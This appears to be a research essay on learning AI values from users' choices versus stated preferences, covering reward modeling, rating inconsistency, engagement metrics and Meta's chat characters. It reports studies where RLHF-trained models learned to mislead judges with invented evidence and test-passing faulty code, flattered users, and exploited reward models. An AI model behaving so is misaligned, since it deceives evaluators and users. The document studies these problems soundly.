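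Beshears and colleagues also still use behavior as evidence. They recommend six ways to infer what serves people from what they do, including requiring people to make an active decision, looking at the choices of well-informed people, and giving more weight to choices made after long experience. Another is to ask people directly. In a passage that Healthcare Economist's *revealed preferences* (2008) quotes, they write that economics "should allow self-reports to have some standing", because such reports reveal something about people's goals and values.

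### Preferences that people form when asked

So far the objections have assumed that people have a preference and that their choices may hide it. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found evidence that sometimes there is no settled preference to find. In experiments that they published in 1971, they offered people pairs of bets such as these:

- a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1
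- a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2

In one experiment, people considered two bets, each worth a little under $4 on average. The first offered a high chance of a small win, and the second a lower chance of a larger win. Many people said they would rather play the first bet but put a higher price on the second. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among gamblers playing with their own money in a Las Vegas casino.

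The casino result is a problem for premise 2. The gamblers' choices and their prices both had real consequences, so both count as revealed preferences, yet they contradict each other. Trusting behavior over statements doesn't help us decide which behavior to trust. Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when asked for it, and that the form of the question affects which considerations they use. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites an experiment in which irrelevant numbers, the last digits of people's social security numbers, changed how much they were willing to pay for goods like chocolate and wine.

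One reply is that people had little reason to hold a firm view because the bets were almost equally good. Nobody's preference between $4 and $400 depends on how they are asked. Experience may also turn a makeshift preference into a settled one, which is a reason to give more weight to the choices people make once they know a product well. The way people are asked is therefore likely to shape their preferences most when the options are close in value or the product is unfamiliar.

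### The same act and opposite values

Armstrong and Mindermann raise a more basic difficulty. They split a person into a reward function, which represents what she values, and a "planner", which turns those values into behavior and includes all her biases and errors. An observer has to infer both from her behavior alone. Suppose a woman can have cake or fruit after lunch and always takes the cake. Here are four explanations.

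| Value of cake to her | Value of fruit to her | How she chooses | What she takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | She takes what she values most | Cake |
| −1 | 0 | She takes what she values least | Cake |
| 0 | 0 | She takes cake, whatever she values | Cake |
| 0 | 1 | She means to take what she values most, but gives in to temptation | Cake |

All four explanations fit her behavior perfectly. An assistant that accepted the first would order her cake, and one that accepted the second or the fourth would order fruit. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behavior and any set of values, some planner would produce that behavior from those values. More observation doesn't help, because their proof already assumes that the observer knows what she would do in every situation. It would help with the coffee drinker, whose response to decaf would show what he wants if he acts sensibly on it.

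When several explanations fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. Turning the first row of the table into the second only requires reversing the values and the rule for choosing, which adds almost nothing to the program's length. The third row needs little more than a description of the behavior. The fourth is the kind of explanation people give of one another, but its program would have to specify what tempts her, when, and how much. A program for a whole person would have to cover every bias, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect people's valuations of chocolate more than of wine. A search for the simplest explanation could therefore easily settle on an absurd one.

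Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, given a reasonable programming language, reversing both the values and the planner leaves an explanation about as simple as before. They only conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex than the absurd ones. In support, they point out, among other things, that people disagree about what is rational and that nobody has yet found a simple method for separating values from errors. Human behavior does come from minds with something like aims and weaknesses, so the realistic explanation might still be one of the shortest. Even then, reversing its values and planner would produce another explanation of about the same length.

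In ordinary life, people assume that others mostly pursue their aims instead of defeating them. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative assumptions" and think people must share many of them, since people often agree about when someone is being irrational. Standard economics relies on them too. Köszegi and Rabin point out that if someone always chooses cake over a painful death, her choices don't rule out that she would be happiest if another person imposed the death on her without asking. No choice of hers could test this, because giving her a choice would mean asking her. Economists rightly reject the idea as absurd.

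Inferring what people value from their choices requires a roughly correct model of how they choose. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments in which a wrong model led to large errors about what people value, and a better model reduced those errors.

Extra data can also help. If the woman says every afternoon that she wishes she had taken the fruit, the fourth explanation becomes more likely than the first, provided she is sincere. Her sincerity is an assumption, but so is the idea that she takes what she values most. Accepting Premise 2 means making the second assumption whenever the two conflict, and her eating the cake can't justify that.

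### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that an assistant shouldn't simply satisfy users' preferences, even if its developer knows exactly what they are. In their view, people work out their preferences from their reasons and values, which a list of preferences leaves out. People may also have values that they can't measure on a single scale. If a woman must choose between a flat near her mother and one near her work, her choice doesn't show that she considers that flat better overall.

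Preferences also change, and an assistant may cause the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes two such cases that have the same mathematical structure, but it may be right to side with a different version of the person in each. If so, no formula based only on that structure can give the right answer in both.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, such as the ideal of a good assistant, and that the people a system affects should negotiate these standards. Li gives the example of AI in hospitals. Nurses may stress holistic care and doctors may stress accurate diagnosis, but both work under shared principles such as respect for patients' autonomy. Averaging the two groups' preferences could lose both their differences and the principles they share.

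Evidence about preferences would still be useful under this proposal. To negotiate a standard, people have to say what they will accept, and a good assistant still needs evidence of whether its user wants the hybrid or the petrol car. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learning from preferences for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh everything on one scale. Choosing headphones is probably such a task, but advising someone on whether to leave a marriage is not. For tasks like the second, premise 2 would not be enough even if it were true, because an accurate record of what people choose would not settle how the assistant ought to act.

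### What premise 2 needs

Premise 2 compares choices with statements, so it requires only that choices be the less misleading of the two. Suppose a man says in a survey that he likes strong coffee but has bought a mild one for ten years. He has tried both, they cost the same, and he kept buying the mild one after the shop rearranged its shelves. He drinks it alone, so he isn't choosing it to be polite. His purchases are surely a better guide than his survey answer to which coffee he likes.

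A woman may say she doesn't want a magazine even though her subscription renews every year. If she has forgotten about the subscription, her statement is a better guide to what she wants than her payments. Those payments recur as reliably as the man's purchases, so a payment record alone wouldn't distinguish the two cases.

Premise 2 holds in a particular case only if the person actively chose between the same options that her statement ranked, and knew what they were. Her choice must not have depended on the default or the order of the list. Her reasons must also be relevant to the question, since boycotting a food company shows what she is willing to support but not what she likes to eat. Finally, in situations of this kind, she must usually choose what she would endorse on reflection.

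A developer can check some of these conditions by experiment, for instance by changing the default or requiring an active choice. For others, such as what a user believed or why she acted, asking her is usually the most direct method. The last condition always requires a judgment about which choices are mistakes, and a developer cannot make that judgment from records of behavior alone.

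## Ratings and comparisons of AI responses as stated preferences

According to premise 3, the ratings and comparisons that developers use to train AI are the same kind of statement as a shopper's answer about what she will buy. If so, developers should expect ratings and comparisons to have the faults that consumer researchers have found in such answers. The mathematics of training supports the premise, since it is almost identical to that of conjoint analysis. But rating a response is different from predicting a purchase, and a rater can't make some of the errors that a shopper can.

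### Training a reward model on choices

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, set out the usual way to train a reward model on comparisons. Suppose an annotator preferred response A to response B, and the model scored them *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub>. The loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible, is then:

loss = −ln [1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)))]

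The expression in square brackets is the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the probability that the reward model assigned to the annotator's choice. The higher this probability, the smaller the loss.

For the user who asked which car would suit a family of four, suppose the reward model scores the table of twelve cars at 1.2 and the short recommendation at 0.8, but the annotator prefers the recommendation. The scores gave that choice a probability of 40 percent, so the loss is 0.91. Training adjusts the model slightly in response to this and many other comparisons. If the scores end up at 1.0 for the table and 1.5 for the recommendation, the probability rises to 62 percent and the loss falls to 0.47. Analysts minimize the same loss when they look for the part-worths that make conjoint choices most probable.

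Ratings need a different formula, so Bansal and colleagues rescale each rating to between 0 and 1 and define the loss as the squared difference between the rescaled rating and the model's score on the same scale.

| | Conjoint analysis | Reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent | A possible buyer, choosing for herself | Often a paid annotator, judging for a user |
| Options | Products that the researcher puts together, often with "none" | Responses that an AI model wrote, usually without "none" |
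| Features | The researcher lists them and varies them separately | Nobody lists them, and the model has to find them in the text |
| Result | A part-worth for each feature, often for each person | One score for the whole response, usually the same for all users |
| Stakes | None, unless one choice is binding | Usually none |

Two of these differences make reward modeling harder. Without a "none" option, an annotator has to pick a winner even when both responses are bad. Some developers let annotators mark a tie, but Bansal and colleagues had to drop the ties before training because this loss can't use them.

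The other difficulty is that features of responses tend to be correlated. Longer responses usually contain more information, so a reward model may not distinguish a preference for information from a preference for length. If it rewards length, the assistant will learn to pad its responses.

### Judging instead of predicting

Most ratings and comparisons are stated preferences, not revealed ones, because nothing happens to an annotator who picks the worse response. Chen and Zheng nevertheless call the ratings in the PRISM dataset revealed preferences. This label has a slight basis. As *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains, participants continued each conversation with the model whose first response they had rated highest, so that rating had a small real consequence.

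Some judgments of texts have larger consequences than an annotator's rating. An editor who accepts a story has to publish it, for example, while an annotator who prefers a story never has to see it again. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) collects 317 million judgments that people such as editors, jurors and voters had already made for their own purposes.

A rating differs from a purchase intention because the rater is judging a response in front of her, not promising to do something later. She can't forget to follow through, find the product sold out, or buy her usual brand out of habit, so most of the clearer causes of the gap between consumers' intentions and behavior don't apply.

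Other causes do carry over, in a changed form:

- People want to seem cooperative. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that survey respondents without an opinion often give an answer anyway, and annotators have to give one to finish the task.
- Immediate pleasure can count for too much. A flattering response may be enjoyable to read and unhelpful the next day.
- Some ratings contain a hidden forecast. To judge a joke, a reader only has to notice whether she laughs. To judge advice about a mortgage, she has to guess how it would turn out.

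Unlike shoppers, annotators often judge on behalf of someone else, so their preferences may not match the user's. An annotator comparing two explanations of a tax rule may prefer the simpler one, even though the user who asked was an accountant.

Comparisons of AI responses resemble the hypothetical choices in conjoint studies more than they resemble purchase intentions. The responses have no prices, so people's tendency to overstate what they would pay may matter less here. Reading a response still takes time, and annotators, who are paid for that time, may mind a long response less than a busy user would.

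### Rating and comparing the same responses

If people have settled preferences about AI responses, it shouldn't matter much whether they rate the responses one at a time or compare them in pairs. Bansal and colleagues tested this by collecting ratings on a seven-point scale and separate comparisons of the same responses. They then converted the ratings into comparisons, so that a response with a 5 beat one with a 4. The two formats disagreed on 59.4 percent of 500 pairs judged by people, and on 58 percent of about 42,000 pairs judged by GPT-3.5, an AI model standing in for annotators. (The paper's introduction gives these two figures the other way round.)

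Most of the human disagreements involved a tie.

| Result for people | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Both formats gave the same result | 40.6% |
| One format gave a tie and the other a winner | 45.0% |
| The two formats gave opposite winners | 14.2% |

Ties are common on a seven-point scale, especially when people give many responses the top score, as they did here. Someone who gives two responses a 7 may still prefer one of them, so the disagreement rate of nearly 60 percent overstates the problem. But even when people favored one response in both the ratings and the comparison, they favored a different one in each about a third of the time. Picking at random would have led to disagreement only half the time.

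Some of this comes from people being inconsistent in any format. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants repeated 75 comparisons in a second session and preferred the same response in 68 percent of them. The figure was 74 percent when they had first called one response much better, and 59 percent when they had called it slightly better. Bansal and colleagues also found that the pairs on which the two formats gave different results were closer in quality. Annotators seem to resemble the gamblers who set prices that contradicted their choices between nearly equal bets.

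More recent studies confirm that the two formats give different results, though not so dramatically. Kirk and colleagues had 530 people rate and rank the same four AI models after talking to all of them. The highest-rated model also ranked first in 69 percent of trials, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) had the same experts rate and compare 150 Chinese paintings rather than AI responses. The experts agreed more when they compared paintings (0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when they rated them (0.70). One likely reason is that people use rating scales differently, so that one expert's 3 is another's 4. Comparisons avoid this problem but don't show how good each painting is, so Zhao and colleagues used paintings with agreed ratings as reference points for the scale.

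The format judges used also affected which assistant looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both supplied by GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. Human judges then compared the results with those of a reference model. The assistant won 33.9 percent of the time without a reward model, 39.2 percent with the one trained on ratings, and 45.1 percent with the one trained on comparisons. The large advantage of training on comparisons disappeared when the judges gave ratings instead, with training on ratings improving the assistant's result by 5.0 percentage points and training on comparisons by 4.3.

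### Ratings without a preference behind them

Some PRISM participants happened to rate the same exchange more than once, and Ghafouri and colleagues used these repeats to look for unstable ratings. One participant saw the same friendly offer to help three times in reply to "Hello" and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In 20 percent of 683 pairs of identical or nearly identical exchanges, the two scores differed by at least 15 points.

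The researchers examined 44 such differences in which the exchanges were identical. They judged that 57 percent involved content, such as greetings, that gave people no real basis for a preference. Another 32 percent seemed to involve preferences that people had constructed on the spot. One person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

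Erratic scores for greetings may do little harm, because random errors mostly cancel out over many ratings, but errors that lean in one direction don't. In a second dataset, in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, the less consistent half gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results toward leniency. Random clicking may be a simpler explanation for part of this. Someone who clicks at random will average about 50, so if most of the requests really are harmful, careless raters will look lenient without having lenient views. The average is wrong under either explanation, but whether removing these annotators would produce a better reward model remains an open question.

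### Stated priorities and actual ratings

PRISM participants first rated the importance of seven qualities, including safety and creativity. They rated helpfulness and factuality highest, at about 89 out of 100 each. Chen and Zheng asked whether these priorities matched people's later ratings of responses. Up to four models had answered each opening request, so the researchers could compare one person's ratings of different answers to the same question.

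Length mattered more than any other measured feature, although the survey had no question about it. Other things being equal, a response one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher out of 100. Lists and headings raised the score by 1.9 points, and refusals or reminders that the speaker was an AI lowered it by 2.1. However, the models had instructions to stay under 50 words, so a longer response was often just more complete. A preference for 60 words over 30 may not extend to responses of several hundred words.

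To test the stated priorities, Chen and Zheng first measured the seven qualities with simple text features. They counted numbers and names to gauge factual content, for example, and phrases such as "be careful" to gauge safety. People who said they cared more about a quality did not, on average, give detectably more weight to the matching feature.

The result changed when the researchers measured how people perceived the models. People who prioritized a quality such as factuality, safety or creativity gave higher ratings to models that other participants had found stronger in it. The link was specific to each quality and disappeared when the researchers deliberately matched each priority with the wrong quality. It was also modest, with people rewarding a quality by about 0.85 points more for each standard deviation higher they placed it among their priorities.

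People's stated priorities were somewhat related to their ratings, but the text features were a poor measure of what people had meant. How many numbers and names a response contained hardly predicted whether participants found it factual, and its length was a better predictor. Someone who says she values facts may therefore rate longer responses higher because they seem more informative to her. That wouldn't make her statement insincere, but the study didn't check whether the longer responses were more accurate.

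More concrete statements were more informative about concrete features such as length. After their conversations, some participants wrote that they wanted shorter or longer responses. Those who asked for shorter ones gave length less weight in later conversations, but people's rankings of the seven qualities didn't predict how much weight they gave it. The rules Chen and Zheng used to find such requests missed about four in five of them, so the strength of the link is uncertain. The questions about abstract qualities, like the green detergent survey that left out the price, didn't describe the choice people later faced.

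### Predicting one person's choices

Personal information did little to improve predictions. Chen and Zheng's model of what participants liked in general ordered 65.8 percent of pairs of new responses correctly. Adding a participant's concrete requests raised this by 0.13 percentage points. No other kind of personal information did better, and adding stated priorities gave no detectable improvement. Replacing the general model with a more flexible one, without any personal information, added 1.11 points.

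Learning from the ratings that a person had given in other conversations didn't help either, so these results don't favor behavior over statements. Participants differed in how much they cared about length, but the typical person had only six conversations, which was too little data to learn from. When the researchers estimated a person's tastes separately from each half of their conversations, the two estimates were almost unrelated.

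In *LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), 60 readers answered a questionnaire about their reading habits and tastes, then chose the excerpt they preferred in each of 100 pairs of short literary excerpts. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the other ten with 75.8 percent accuracy. The best model that relied on the questionnaire reached 62 to 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

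This result favors learning from choices, but the advantage may be smaller than it looks. The 75.8 percent is probably too high, because the researchers kept whichever version of the model did best on the ten test choices. A simpler model trained on the same 90 choices reached only about 62 percent, no better than the questionnaire. The questionnaire also asked about things like favorite genres and rich characters, which are hard to recognize in 150 words. Chung and colleagues suggest that their questions may have been too narrow, that they may have had too few readers, or that people's stated tastes may contradict their choices.

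The study also doesn't compare what people say with what they do in the sense that premise 2 requires. Chung and colleagues call the choices revealed preferences, but nobody had to buy or finish the book. They found that judgments of particular texts predict other such judgments better than general descriptions of taste do, which is an argument for using comparisons to train AI.

In 2025, Kirk and colleagues tested personalization by bringing back 530 of the PRISM participants to talk to four versions of a model without knowing which was which. The participants picked a favorite after one response from each.

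| Version of the model | How often people chose it |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's 2023 ratings and adapted to the individual's | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's 2023 ratings | 28.5% |
| Generic | 22.0% |
| Generic, with a written description of the user | 17.7% |

Most of the benefit came from training on the pooled ratings. After full conversations, participants rated the individually adapted version only about 1.5 points out of 100 above the pooled one. The version with the written description did worst, largely because its responses were shorter. The descriptions weren't obviously out of date, since 92 percent of participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences. But people easily agree with their own words, and 47 percent edited theirs when given the chance.

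### Convincing answers and correct ones

Even a sincere, stable rating of what someone likes can be mistaken about the response. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes such mistakes more common. They used programming problems and questions about a long passage, both of which had known answers.

For the reading questions, the researchers trained one reward model on comparisons between chatbots made by members of the public. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. They then gave 35 people up to three minutes to judge each answer to the reading questions, and ten students up to ten minutes to judge each program.

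Training raised people's approval of the reading answers by 9.4 percentage points and of the programs by 14.3 points, but hardly any more of the answers or programs were correct. The judges had become worse at spotting errors. In another version of the reading task, which used a reward model built from people's evaluations of similar arguments, the judges approved 41 percent of the wrong answers before training and 65 percent after. The assistant had learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the judges' tests and were harder to read.

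Hypothetical bias can't explain this, because the judges had a stake in being right. They earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one. Incentive alignment gives people a reason to answer carefully, but not the time or knowledge to find a hidden error. Giving more time to the people who supply the training data may not be enough either, since the reward model in the second version of the reading task was trained on data from evaluators who had no time limit.

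The models in this experiment were small even in 2024, and training has changed since, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current assistants. Ghafouri and colleagues discuss the possibility that human preferences will matter less as developers rely more on rewards that a computer can verify, such as whether a program passes thorough tests. They add that human judgments remain central to safety training, personalization and evaluation. Those areas often have no such test.

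### Flattering advice

Personal advice is one such area. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. Sycophancy here means the tendency of AI models to flatter users or agree with them too readily.

Two experiments with 1,604 participants tested the effects of flattering advice. In the first, participants imagined being in a conflict where online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, and read advice that either took their side or didn't. In the second, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI model over eight rounds. The table shows how the flattering advice changed participants' average answers compared with the other advice.

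| | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the advice's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |

People thus gave better ratings to advice that made them less willing to apologize or make amends. But willingness to apologize is a stated intention, which consumer researchers know may not match behavior, and the researchers didn't check whether participants later apologized. In the second experiment, some participants may also have been in the right, since the researchers heard only one side of each conflict.

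Kirk and colleagues provide newer evidence that training on ratings encourages flattery. An AI grader scored responses on scales from 1 to 10. The versions trained on the 2023 ratings scored 0.50 points higher than the others for sycophancy and 0.63 higher for presenting themselves as a companion instead of a tool. Participants gave higher ratings to responses with either trait, even among conversations of similar length. But each extra point for specific, tailored content was associated with 4.9 more rating points, about twice the 2.3 for sycophancy. Raters seem both to recognize useful advice and to like flattery.

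Replacing ratings with behavior wouldn't by itself solve this problem. In both of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants also said they were more likely to return to the flattering model. If they do, return visits will favor flattery just as ratings do.

### What ratings do well

A user may open the same assistant every morning because it came with her phone, so her visits are weak evidence of whether its answers are better than another assistant's. If she instead compares two unlabeled responses to the same request, she can judge their quality without the influence of habit, brand or convenience. The developer also decides which responses she sees and in what order, so these comparisons avoid several of the problems that make ordinary choices hard to interpret.

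Ghafouri and colleagues, who are among the sharper critics of such data, accept that many comparisons probably reflect stable preferences, particularly when one response is clearly better. They also note that comparing two actual responses can be more direct than answering an abstract question. The *PRISM-X* results support this view. In blind tests, people who had rated responses in 2023 preferred models built from those ratings two years later. Longer responses explain much of that preference, but the individually adapted version kept an advantage after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length.

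In 72 percent of cases in the same study, the model a person rated highest was also the one they said they would pay most for. Ratings and rankings agreed much less often with behavior, measured by which model people wrote to first and how much they wrote to it. The top model was the same in only 30 to 39 percent of cases, not far above the 25 percent expected by chance. This mismatch doesn't show that the ratings were wrong, because a person may write more to a model that misunderstood them.

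Premise 3 is therefore right that most ratings are stated preferences, but wrong if it means they share the faults of purchase intentions. A developer can trust a rating more when the person giving it can see more of what matters. A reader comparing two jokes has nearly all the evidence she needs, while a patient comparing two treatment plans has to guess which would make her better. To learn which plan was better for her, a developer would need to ask her again later or find out what happened.

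## Logged behavior and user reactions as training signals

According to the argument for building AI from behavior, developers should learn from what users do instead of what they say. Logs have advantages for this. For example, a user who asks an assistant to fix her program has a task of her own and will find out whether the fix works, while a paid annotator is usually judging on someone else's behalf. If the fix fails, the user will probably come back with the same error, and the log will record that too.

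Logs are also plentiful, whereas ratings are rare. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, analyzed about 36,000 turns of conversation between 372 Google developers and a coding assistant. The developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only 0.6 percent of those turns.

Usage logs share the weaknesses of other revealed preferences, since defaults, habits and false beliefs all affect what people do. Training on these logs adds another problem, because rewarding an assistant for a user behavior, such as longer conversations, can reinforce any way of producing it, including ways that don't benefit users.

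### How more use can mean less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) introduces a model of online platforms with the example of a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and wonders whether to refill it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. The model splits each user into an impulsive system, which reacts only to the item in front of it, and a reflective system, which thinks ahead. It treats the reflective system's preferences as the user's real ones.

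For a woman who watches short videos, it works like this:

1. Her reflective system decides whether to open the app, based on how good a visit is likely to be overall.
2. While she still wants to watch, each video is worth *v* to her on average. The time it takes would have been worth *W* if she had spent it on something else.
3. After each video, she still wants more with probability *q*. Otherwise she has had enough, and any further videos are worth nothing to her.
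4. With probability *p*, a video appeals to her impulsive system and she goes straight on to the next one. She can stop only when this doesn't happen.

On average, she watches 1 / (1 − *q*) videos that she wants and then another *p* / (1 − *p*) before she manages to stop. Therefore:

session length = 1 / (1 − *q*) + *p* / (1 − *p*)

benefit to her = (*v* − *W*) / (1 − *q*) − *W* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

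Suppose *v* is 2 and *W* is 1, so she gains 1 from each video she wants and loses 1 on each extra one. The company that runs the app tries two new designs. Design A makes the videos harder to stop watching, for instance by ending each one on a cliffhanger. Design B offers more variety, so it takes her longer to have had enough.

| | *q* | *p* | Videos she wants | Extra videos | Session length | Benefit to her |
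|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current app | 4/5 | 1/2 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Design A | 4/5 | 3/4 | 5 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Design B | 6/7 | 1/2 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 6 |

The company sees only the session length. Both designs raise it from six videos to eight, so they look equally successful, although A halves her benefit and B increases it by half.

If the company keeps moving toward design A, her sessions get longer until *p* reaches 5/6, when she watches ten videos and gains nothing on balance. If *p* rises any further, she will stop opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a company can change only *p*, the design that maximizes use leaves the user with no net benefit. The company would be baffled, because it would see her use rise steadily until she suddenly quit.

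The company in this model wants only to make its users happy, but it goes wrong because it infers their happiness from how long they stay. The model doesn't imply that every tempting video is bad. If a change makes videos both more valuable and harder to stop watching, the user's benefit can rise with her use at first and then fall.

The model assumes that only the reflective system's preferences count. A critic could dispute this, because a user who thinks only about how she ought to spend her evenings may undervalue silly videos that she enjoys. The model also assumes that she correctly predicts how good an average visit will be. Her decision to open the app is then better evidence of benefit than how long she stays, but it doesn't show how much benefit she expects. If she overestimates her self-control, as people who buy gym memberships sometimes do, she may keep coming back even though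 the visits make her worse off.

### Long conversations with assistants

Talking to an assistant takes more effort than watching the next video, so the impulsive system may have less influence. But a long conversation can still reflect either satisfaction or frustration. Nam and colleagues used an AI model to judge whether each message from the Google developers sounded pleased or frustrated. Conversations with a negative tone lasted about ten turns on average, compared with six for positive and four for neutral. Longer conversations give people more chances to complain, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a company that treated length as a sign of satisfaction would partly be rewarding its assistant for failing to solve users' problems.

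Some long conversations are harmful in a different way. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) studied the logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that their use of chatbots had harmed them psychologically. After a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages at a similar point. Conversations also tended to continue longer after the chatbot presented itself as sentient.

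These 19 people are not typical users, and the correlation doesn't show that the romantic messages kept them talking. People who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely both to continue and to declare their love. But the cause may not matter for training. A model trained on such logs to predict whether a user will continue would give high scores to declarations of love either way, and an assistant trained on those scores would learn to make them.

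### What people engage with and what they want to see

Social media companies have relied on behavior for years, so their products offer a test of the argument's conclusion. In April 2023, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a post or linger on it for at least two minutes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of 806 users' Twitter feeds from February 2023. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten posts the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The second set served as a baseline, because people who follow angry accounts will see angry posts under any ranking.

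The users then read all the posts in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see posts like each one. Compared with the baseline, the algorithm favored posts that expressed strong emotion and hostility toward the other political side, and reading its choices made people feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. So the extra time didn't mean the algorithm was better at choosing political posts that people wanted to see.

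Milli and colleagues also built a third feed from the posts that each user said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the feed ranked by engagement, but it may have contained more posts that agreed with the user's views. Whether that is a defect depends partly on what users would want on reflection, since some would be glad of a more agreeable feed and others would be sorry to learn they were missing the other side's arguments.

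Nobody used this third feed. The researchers assembled it afterward from posts they had already collected, so the audit can't show whether people would have been happier with it after a month. Some users may also have been reluctant to admit that they enjoy hostile posts. Even so, they were judging posts they had just read, which is easier than predicting what they would like.

Companies can use both kinds of evidence. Many platforms already ask users about individual posts, train a model to predict the answers, and include the predictions in their rankings. At a workshop that Milli and colleagues describe, 18 experts from seven platforms agreed that using these predictions can make users more likely to stay. So even a company that cares only about behavior may do better if it also asks people what they want.

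Some kinds of engagement are also better evidence than others. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) audited the same platform, now called X, in the autumn of 2024. They compared the values 715 American users said they held, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values expressed in posts. The table shows the average correlations, where 1 means the two rankings of values are identical and −1 means they are exactly reversed.

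| Posts | Correlation with users' stated values |
|---|---|
| Posts from accounts they followed | 0.30 |
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.15 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 for Democrats, 0.28 for Republicans |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 for Democrats, 0.22 for Republicans |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 for Democrats, 0.06 for Republicans |

People's likes and reposts fitted their values fairly well, but their replies hardly did. One likely reason is that people often reply to a post to argue with it. In code the company published in 2023, the algorithm weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. If it still did, a user who kept arguing with posts she disliked would have received more of them. Epstein and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it directly, and their figures for individual engagement come from only 961 actions by 149 people.

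### Why Meta did not reward user reactions directly

Meta ran into similar problems when it trained its chat characters. Nie and colleagues built models to predict five reactions to a character's response: continuing the conversation, a "love" emoji, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, and written feedback. The predictions of continuing and of a thumbs-up looked promising at first. In a small study, using them to evaluate different versions of the characters gave similar results to using the reward model trained on annotators' comparisons.

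But the team then noticed several ways in which these predictors would mislead training:

- When a character asked a clarifying question, users often waited for the final answer before clicking thumbs-up. The predictor therefore favored wordy answers over questions that would have led to better ones.
- Users tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when a character was likely to be thanking them or wishing them a good night. The predictor came to favor flattery.
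- Some activities drew a much higher share of positive reactions than others. A predictor could do well by recognizing whether the user was engaged in, say, romantic role-play or making images, without judging the response at all.
- The predictors relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation and too little on the latest response.

In each case the user may have meant the click sincerely. But the click depended on when she made it and what she was doing, and the predictor attributed it to the response just before it.

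Meta therefore used the two predictors only to help select training examples. For each user message, it generated several responses, ranked them with the reward model and the predictors together, and trained the characters on the top-ranked one. This limits the harm a flawed predictor can do, because it only helps choose among a few ordinary responses. Reinforcement learning would instead have kept pushing the characters toward whatever raised the predicted score, and exploiting the predictors' flaws would have been among the easiest ways to raise it.

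Such a search can exploit even a reward model trained on comparisons, as happened with Meta's version 12 release. On conversations taken from real users, the reward model scored the new version's responses higher than the old version's 70.7 percent of the time, an unusually high figure. On conversations from internal testing, it did so only 43.7 percent of the time. In a public test, engagement fell by 2.9 percent. The characters had also begun to use far more emojis. Afterward, the team treated any figure above 65 percent as a warning that a version had learned to exploit the reward model instead of improving.

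None of this made Meta doubt engagement as a goal. Seven of the eight versions it released after the public launch raised engagement in week-long tests. The largest increases were 8.8 percent in breadth (which reflects how regularly people used the characters) and 19.4 percent in depth (which reflects how much they used them when they did). In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, breadth is a little like the decision to open the app, and depth is like the length of a session. Depth could increase because of a change like design A or one like design B, and these tests can't distinguish them.

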